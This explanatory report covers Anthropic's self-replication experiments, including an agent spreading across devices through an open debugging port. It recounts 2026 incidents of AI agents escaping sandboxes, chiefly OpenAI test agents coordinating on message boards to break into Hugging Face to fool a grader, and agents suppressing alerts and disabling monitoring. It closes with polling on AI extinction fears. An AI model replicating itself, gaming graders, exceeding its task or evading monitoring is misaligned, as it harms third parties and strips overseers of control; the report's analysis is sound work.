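In the first experiment, on computing power, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, small devices that play online video on a television, for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers divided it among all 15. Each box did two consecutive stages of the model's calculation and sent the result to the next box over the local network, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 18 words a minute, since a token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.

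People set up those boxes, but the second experiment tested whether a model could do the setup itself on unfamiliar equipment. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B to get another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on nine types of hardware, from hobbyists' circuit boards and Apple computers to large servers. It succeeded on eight. Installing this kind of software often fails because of a missing driver or the wrong version of some component, and conventional malware can't deal with unexpected problems like these.

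In the third experiment, the researchers let the model learn from experience without retraining it. Each generation of agents wrote notes about what had worked and what hadn't, and the next generation read them. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* compares this to the theory of the naturalist Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Sharing notes offers a way around a small model's limited ability, because many agents can reuse a solution that one of them found.

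The fourth experiment came closest to actual spreading. The researchers set up eight simulated Android devices in an isolated network and placed an agent running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on one of them. It moved from device to device through a debugging port that required no password, copied files across and started Llama 3.1 8B on each. In four of five trials it reached all eight devices, and in the fifth it reached seven.

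GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices. It therefore ran on a separate server throughout and handled the reasoning for every hop. The model it left behind was much weaker and could not have continued the job. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the models small enough for the cheap devices can't finish the sequence. No other open-weight model in the test completed it alone. The weaker ones could ask a larger model for help but made little use of that option.

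According to Centrum.cz, some boxes of this sort leave the factory with that port open, and Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, spread through such boxes. The test was therefore fairly realistic for the worst devices on the market, but for a phone or a branded television, the open port removed the main obstacle. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the missing password makes their results an upper bound (Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

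Saxton, who writes about AI security, ran a more modest experiment at home. He put a model with one billion parameters on the computer that controls some of his lights, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could use. The model followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. A one-evening test of one tiny model proves little, but it gives some idea of what currently fits on a single cheap device.

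### How far this answers the objection

Thickstun was talking about the smartest models, and Anthropic's experiments mostly support him. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that could run the whole sequence, needed a proper server. Just loading it would fill the memory of more than 250 boxes with 4 gigabytes each. Anthropic replies that small models are improving, and that one day a model that fits on 15 boxes may be able to do what GLM-5.2 does now. The Qwen results in Palisade's study also suggest this.

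An agent could also avoid moving its weights by stealing the login details of people who pay for a commercial model and running on their accounts, as TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* describes a similar danger from agents whose character and aims are stored in a few text files. Such an agent could copy the files to a new machine and keep using the same commercial model. This is far easier than moving a terabyte of weights, but the company that runs the model can shut the agent down by blocking the account.

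An AI worm might also try to earn money by selling its services on a freelancing site. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, a group of 15 infected machines would make only about a dollar a month and would have no time left to spread the worm.

### What the numbers imply

That estimate follows from the boxes' speed of 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens take nearly 30 days. A 500-token answer, which a commercial chatbot writes in seconds, takes 21 minutes.

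Zhou and Freeman estimate that, at the speed of the boxes, setting up inference would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the larger Gemma model. They expect the number of infected devices to double in a matter of "days". Suppose a replicator starts with 15 devices and doubles every three days, or every seven:

| Day | Devices if they double every 3 days | Devices if they double every 7 days |
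|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 21 | 1,920 | 120 |
| 42 | 245,760 | 960 |
| 63 | about 31 million | 7,680 |
| 84 | about 4 billion | 61,440 |

Growing from 15 devices to about two million, the size of Kimwolf, takes 17 doublings. That would take 51 days at the faster rate and 119 days at the slower one.

Tom's Hardware gives a much more reassuring figure of around 6,300 years of work for one agent, which it gets by multiplying two million devices by 28 hours. The multiplication is roughly right, but one agent would not do all the work, since each new group of infected devices would help to infect others. If the number of infected devices kept doubling, half of all the work would happen in the last doubling.

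The table is probably too pessimistic in other ways. Its figures are right only if every attempt succeeds and the world never runs out of weak devices, which is why the last row shows an implausible four billion. A group must also be able to prepare its successors quickly. If 15 boxes running Gemma had to spend 71 hours on each of 15 new boxes, one after another, the first doubling would take 44 days. They could double in a few days only if they solved the problem once and reused the solution on identical boxes.

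Distance would also cause delays, because messages take longer to travel between homes in different cities than between Anthropic's machines, which shared a local network. Tom's Hardware adds that moving files of several gigabytes and keeping the parts of a divided model in contact would create so much traffic that defenders could easily spot it. A worm would therefore have to spread slowly to stay hidden, which would give defenders more time.

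The table's most important omission is any defence against the replicator. Internet providers can cut off infected networks, and *Anthropic предупреждает* cites a clean-up of the Mirai botnet that removed 92% of infections in 14 days, equivalent to halving the number every 3.8 days. If every provider acted that quickly, a replicator that would otherwise double every seven days would shrink, and one that would otherwise double every three days would take about two weeks to double. A real clean-up would be patchier, and Zhou and Freeman expect an AI botnet to adapt to defences. The outcome depends heavily on how fast the replicator spreads and how fast defenders remove it, and nobody has measured either rate for an AI worm.

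Even if it succeeded, the worm would not gain much computing power. Two million devices in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, and Anthropic estimates their combined output at roughly that of 40 H100s, Nvidia chips that data centres buy by the thousand. Other kinds of device would add more, and a worm wouldn't need to run a model on every machine it controlled. But Kimwolf reached two million devices without taking over the internet, and adding slow model output equivalent to 40 H100s wouldn't obviously change that. The experiments make an AI botnet that is hard to remove more plausible. They offer little support for Amodei's claim about the entire internet, which would require a system that can also break into well-defended machines.

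### The charge of exaggeration

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the paper interesting but said it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists related complaints that the tests were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that nothing in the tests amounted to self-replication.

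Anthropic does have something to gain. It sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret, and all the small models in the study came from competitors who give theirs away. The paper's title also suggests an ability that, according to the text, is still months away: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Zhou and Freeman expect a future "awash with agents", some of them outside human control, but they label this, their boldest statement, as a prediction that goes beyond their experiments. Martin's charge fits the title and Amodei's forecast better than it fits the results. Outsiders can also check part of the work, since 15 boxes cost about $825 and anyone can download Gemma.

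Other specialists took the danger more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that he was troubled by the thought of a worm that could improvise. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but said nobody knows how likely it is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

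Anthropic's most precise prediction is that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. Its researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They estimated when small models will reach the score at which models start to complete the sequence. This assumes that a small model with the same score would be equally dependable over a long task, but dependability was the small models' greatest weakness in the tests. When Saxton wrote on 22 October, the deadline was ten weeks away. The prediction will be easy to check by giving a model of that size the same eight devices, with no help from a larger model, and counting how many it reaches.

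## Real incidents of AI agents leaving their test environments

In the experiments on copying, researchers chose the target machines and told the agents to reach them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. It is the best-documented case of its kind, because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long account on 26 August. Smaller cases occurred before and after it, and none of them was a full escape.

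### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was training several research models, many of them in sandboxes with no internet access and no way for agents to contact one another. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied approved software. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking whether others had found a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

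On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. OpenAI closed the security gap it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. It then resumed testing with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI left out some of the safeguards that protect its public products.

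Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place where other agents could see its messages and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

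*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, passed on notes when they were running out of time, and made rules about who could change shared files. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

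The attack had mostly died down by the time Hugging Face stopped it. Early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, probably because an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. Agents were still at work inside OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster before a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

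The agents did little damage for the amount of access they had. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. They also ran programs on dozens of the company's servers, obtained login details for its internal messaging system and copied some private test data to a public page. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they also got into four other online services. The damage could have been much worse, since one agent held a key that would have let it delete running Hugging Face machines. It wrote that it should not use the key because of the ethical risks.

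### What the agents were trying to do

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His company's investigators thought it was looking for the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked, so that they could fool it.

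An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30.

Hundreds of the agents attacked a company to get past a check that OpenAI's grader did not make. The grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have got full marks days earlier by submitting it.

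Much of this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Another had doubts until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, or tricking a person into giving access. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found no more than six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did.

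The figures for agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. As Fortune also notes, they looked mainly at one week in July. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. It was also outside their remit to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, that is one of the questions METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents.

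### Other cases in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had used some of the computing power meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer. Nobody had told it to do either. An escaped system would need money and computing power, so this case resembles the popular story of an AI escaping more closely than most. But mining on the developer's own machines is much easier than earning enough to pay for a server elsewhere.

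Anthropic has reported two kinds of incident. Gold's *What went wrong* (CNN, 2026) recounts that earlier in 2026 the company told a model to break out of its sandbox. The model succeeded and then emailed an Anthropic researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky, but also quite silly* attributes this to a "miscommunication" that accidentally gave the models internet access, so they did not have to escape their test environment first.

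We can't tell from these reports how often agents behave this way, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests went smoothly. In a UK AISI study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and it would apply only to similar tests.

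In September, news emerged that an OpenAI agent had got into a database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that the agent was doing research at the time. If so, this case is more worrying than the July attack in one respect, because the agent had not been practising computer attacks. OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had used a public wiki as a message board.

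California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its complaint describes further incidents. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

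Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state says OpenAI had made 27 of them public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging Face Hack* says that in all 80 cases OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, and that nobody has independently confirmed that they were attacks. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. ITPro mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be reviewing tens of thousands of incidents. These figures are so far apart that they must cover different things, so neither is a good measure of how common serious cases are.

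By November, people were making similar complaints about products in everyday use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's agent Muse reminded an employee to answer a private message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although the employee did not remember giving it access. Meta called such cases isolated. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, said that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had made 31 failed attempts in five days to open employees' apps. One user had told the bot four times not to act on its own. NewCore profits from such worries, but it was describing an agent that ignored a plain instruction during ordinary work, with no sandbox or impossible task involved.

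| Date | System | Breaking out or breaking in | Whose goal it served | Harm done | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported December 2025 | Experimental agent, researchers linked to Alibaba | Breaking out | Unclear; nobody asked for the mining | Lost computing power | The researchers found and reported it |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic model | Breaking out | The testers', who told it to get out | None reported | It emailed a researcher |
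| June 2026 | OpenAI agent, Medicare database | Breaking in | Apparently its research task | Access to non-public data, according to California | Became public in September |
| July 2026 | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Both | The agents' aim of passing the test | Stolen login details and some private data | Hugging Face locked the agents out; OpenAI later stopped the tests |
| Disclosed 30 July 2026 | Anthropic models | Breaking in | Apparently the assigned tests | Three organisations breached | Anthropic disclosed it |
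| August 2026 | Agents in a UK AISI study | Unauthorised actions online | Not reported | Not reported | UK AISI recorded it in 10 of 122 runs |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI research model | Breaking out, according to California | Not reported | None reported | Reviewers intervened after about two hours |
| November 2026 | xAI's Grok Bot | Attempts to break in | Unclear; one user had forbidden it | None reported | All 31 attempts failed |

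In every case where the reports describe the setting, the model kept running on computers that its developer or its ordinary users controlled.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many headlines called the July agents rogue. Vishal Misra says they did what OpenAI had trained them to do, and told Ortutay that their training had rewarded them for exchanging messages. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works for the security company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed the attack on negligence and did not think an extremely capable AI had gone rogue. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy".

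OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company trains some agents to work in teams, and believes their habit of communicating spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. One of the training runs behind the research model rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI also had software that reads chains of thought and raises an alarm, but did not use it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

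But Misra's description leaves out ExploitGym's instructions, which told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other method. The agents often wrote that they were breaking these rules. OpenAI had trained them to pass tests and told them to follow the rules, and when the two conflicted, most of them chose to pass. That is misalignment in the ordinary sense, which does not require an agent to have a secret plan. OpenAI has concluded that alignment failed as much as security did, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

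Anthony Aguirre fears that an AI agent could arrange to run on outside computers, whatever its motive. He grants that an AI might have no clear reason to attack a hospital, but thinks people could use one to do so for ransom or political ends. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objects to the word "rogue" because it gives companies an excuse. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that when a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible and can't blame the dog for going rogue.

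The choice of word matters because it suggests a remedy. If negligence was the whole problem, companies can solve it with better sandboxes. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that a test like this should be run behind an air gap. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of failure and finds that the weak point in three of them was ordinary computer infrastructure. But if the agents are also misaligned, a stronger sandbox contains them without removing their tendency to look for a way out, and they will eventually be put to work outside a sandbox.

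When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That is encouraging, but even a small tendency matters when a company runs many agents and one message is enough to start a board. If, to use invented numbers, one agent in 10,000 would start a board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is about 86%. If the tendency were 100 times weaker, the chance would be about 2% with 20,000 agents, but 63% with a million.

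### How much of the escape story has happened

The incidents best support the third of the six claims in the escape story, that an AI system can escape its makers' confinement. Agents have done this repeatedly, both when told to try and when not. The sandboxes were connected to other systems, so the cases don't show that an agent could cross an air gap.

The incidents also show that a system can break into a company without being a superintelligence. The July agents found software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, which takes skill. But they also spent days trying to outwit an imaginary grader, got in each other's way and made confident predictions that were wrong. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

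The evidence that such agents seek resources and protect themselves is mixed. Of the 100 agents in the analysis of motives, 66 showed a broad interest in obtaining login details or shared computing infrastructure, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. But many agents did little to protect themselves. They volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. A volunteer was told in one message to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath". Bostrom had suggested that an agent with many copies would have little reason to protect any one of them, and these agents behaved that way. They may also have judged that their own tasks were lost, as several wrote.

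None of the cases shows an AI surviving outside. The July agents could send commands to Hugging Face's servers, but the models producing those commands never left OpenAI's computers, and each agent ended with its run. Their knowledge lasted longer because they left it on message boards. After OpenAI erased the first board, new agents built another within about two days, and later agents found it and adopted its methods. This resembles the notes that Anthropic's small models passed from one generation to the next, except that nobody had arranged for the July agents to share what they learned.

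No agent gained control of anything physical, and people stopped every case that needed stopping, though often slowly. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the second message board, and in September a run continued for two hours after the company detected a problem. The October report is more worrying because people can't stop activity that their monitoring misses.

AI as Normal Technology described the agents' poor ability to hide their traces as reassuring. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were hardly trying to hide from people. They did try to deceive the grader, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false records that agents planted, all as small tests. The same technique could mislead a human reviewer. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That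 is a prediction about future systems, but the July agents offer some support for it, because they left more than a million message board entries that investigators could read, and a system trying to avoid human attention would not do that.

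## How widespread the fear is

In late September 2026, a month after the full accounts of the Hugging Face break-in appeared, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an early June poll of voters, only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the questions were also quite different.

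### How the question changes the answer

Four American polls from 2026 asked about AI's threat to humanity. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked people how concerned they were that AI could end humanity. The magazine The Argument asked voters whether this was likely, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In September, the research firm Public First asked people for the news site Politico how large the risk was, and Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the full range of answers. Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were, but about a vaguer danger. Alahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the size of Quinnipiac's sample.

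| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April, 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very small, 7% none, 15% no answer |
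| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

People may say they are "concerned" about a disaster because they think it is likely or because they think it would be very bad. A homeowner can be concerned about fire and still think the house will almost certainly never burn down. Quinnipiac's question was also easier to agree with than YouGov's, since something can threaten human survival without ending it.

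In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents count as fearful if those who answered "moderate" are included, and 37% if they are not. "Moderate" was the middle of five options, which people with no firm view often choose. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the result fairly, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents an estimate of risk as fear.

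People also give answers that seem to conflict. Android Central (2025) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in which most expected AI to destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, because AI could cause a disaster without being superintelligent. But some people probably agreed with each statement without comparing the two.

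The wording of a question affects experts' answers too. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked one group for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

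A survey can show how many people hold a belief, but not whether it is right. Commenting on the Politico poll, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warns against treating majority opinion on this question as a guide to reality. The warning would apply equally if most people had said they weren't worried.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-term data on opinions about AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. YouGov, however, has repeated its question about AI ending the human race. It first asked the question in 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, and asked it again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports that concern was lowest in late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports that it then rose.

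| When YouGov asked | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The recent samples have a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between 43% and 45% means little. The rise from 36% to 45% is probably real, and it happened before the July attack. In the spring of 2026 Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been three years earlier.

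YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. Unless moderates were less worried than both groups, the total must have risen above the spring's 45%. The comparison with 2023 doesn't show how much of the increase among liberals came after the summer. Conservatives could read the same news about OpenAI's agents, but their level of concern hardly changed, so party politics may explain part of the increase. Interfax notes that President Trump had said he saw no threat from AI, while Democrats were calling for tighter control.

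The party gap varies from poll to poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) notes that 17% of each party were almost certain of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that views did not closely follow party or age.

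Before and after the summer, Quinnipiac asked the more general question of whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In mid-March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). In September the figure was 53%, a change well within the margin of error. The summer's incidents therefore had little visible effect on what Americans expect from AI in daily life, even if they made some people more afraid of a catastrophe.

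Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. Almost all the answers came in before the public heard about the Hugging Face attack, so they provide a useful baseline. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years went from 42% to 39%, which is not a significant change. The survey could detect changes in opinion, since opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. The growing hostility to the AI industry in early summer was about data centres near people's homes, and can't have been a reaction to an attack the public hadn't heard of.

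### Everyday harm, loss of control and extinction

Many people worry about AI in general, but the share who do also depends on the answers pollsters offer. In YouGov's spring poll, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 28% expected one on their own lives. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 55%, about twice as high. YouGov offered a neutral answer, which 28% chose, while Quinnipiac asked people to weigh harm against good.

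Far more people worry about losing control to AI than about human extinction. In the YouGov poll, 80% were concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 57% were very concerned, about three times the share who were very concerned about the end of the human race. Only 3% said they would trust the military's AI systems more than its leaders to decide on the use of deadly force. But "a decline of human oversight" could include a bank letting software refuse loans, so it fits the slow, passive loss of control better than an AI that escapes.

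Two September polls asked about AI that acts on its own, which is closer to the escape story. CBS found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people without anyone directing them, and that even more worry about people using AI to harm others. When Quinnipiac asked adults which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. Fear of AI acting on its own is common, but less common than the older worry about people misusing a powerful tool.

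The fear also ranks low among people's concerns. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI off their list. They may think the danger is distant or that nothing can be done about it. Some may have given the pollster a dramatic answer that they don't believe strongly enough to act on. In 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

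The harms people most often expect from AI are more ordinary. In the Annenberg survey, 69% thought AI would be bad for privacy and data security, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. Medical research was the main exception, with 57% expecting a positive effect. This mixture of fear and hope may explain why few people want to ban AI. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered more choices, 47% wanted to slow down and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

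### What feeds the fear

In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI. The sharp rise came in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), after ChatGPT had become famous and senior AI researchers had signed a public warning about extinction. Films about murderous computers, such as the *Terminator* series, had been popular for decades by then, so fiction alone doesn't explain the timing. But it may have supplied the images that came to mind once the news gave people a reason to worry.

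There is little direct evidence about how fiction affects this fear. In a 2018 study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had watched more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have changed their minds, but people who already distrust machines may also enjoy such films more. People can also oppose a type of weapon without believing that AI will escape.

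In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. They were testing a claim that critics of the extinction debate often make, that it draws attention away from these immediate harms. The 10,800 participants across the experiments saw headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then said how worried they were about each kind of danger. Immediate harms concerned them much more than catastrophe throughout.

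These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. But participants only read headlines and answered straight away, while public debate goes on for years. The experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction uses up legislators' time or research funders' budgets, which is what many of the critics mean.

Familiarity with AI seems to go with more fear in one survey and less in another. In the late 2024 poll, 36% of all respondents were concerned about extinction, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two surveys measured different fears, and neither shows what caused them. People who dislike AI avoid it, so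 we can't conclude that using it makes people calmer.

In October 2025, Travis M. and others at the website Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI among Americans. They found that demographic traits accounted for only 8% of the variation in how worried people were. Women and spiritual people were slightly more worried than others. Political views had no significant effect on overall worry, which suggests that much of the gap between liberals and conservatives is recent.

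News can also affect a poll's result. Public First began its interviews for Politico on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Former and current Anthropic employees were also warning at the time that AI could kill everyone. Some of the 63% may have been repeating what they had just heard. Only a later poll with the same wording could show whether the belief lasted.

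### The outages of November 2026

Two months later, between Thursday 12 November and Monday 16 November, several large American computer systems stopped working properly. The failures showed how readily people now connect a breakdown with the story of an AI escaping. Outlook India gives the fullest account of the separate causes.

| Date | What failed | Explanation by 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot, for nearly a day | A software defect that had gone unnoticed for months, extra traffic after a network change, and reduced server capacity |
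| 13 November | Air traffic communications and radar feeds; a nationwide halt to departures lasted almost five hours | A contractor's router installation in Arkansas overloaded a government network |
| 16 November | Transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines departures, for about 100 minutes | A separate system outage; pilots reported trouble with a program that calculates an aircraft's weight |

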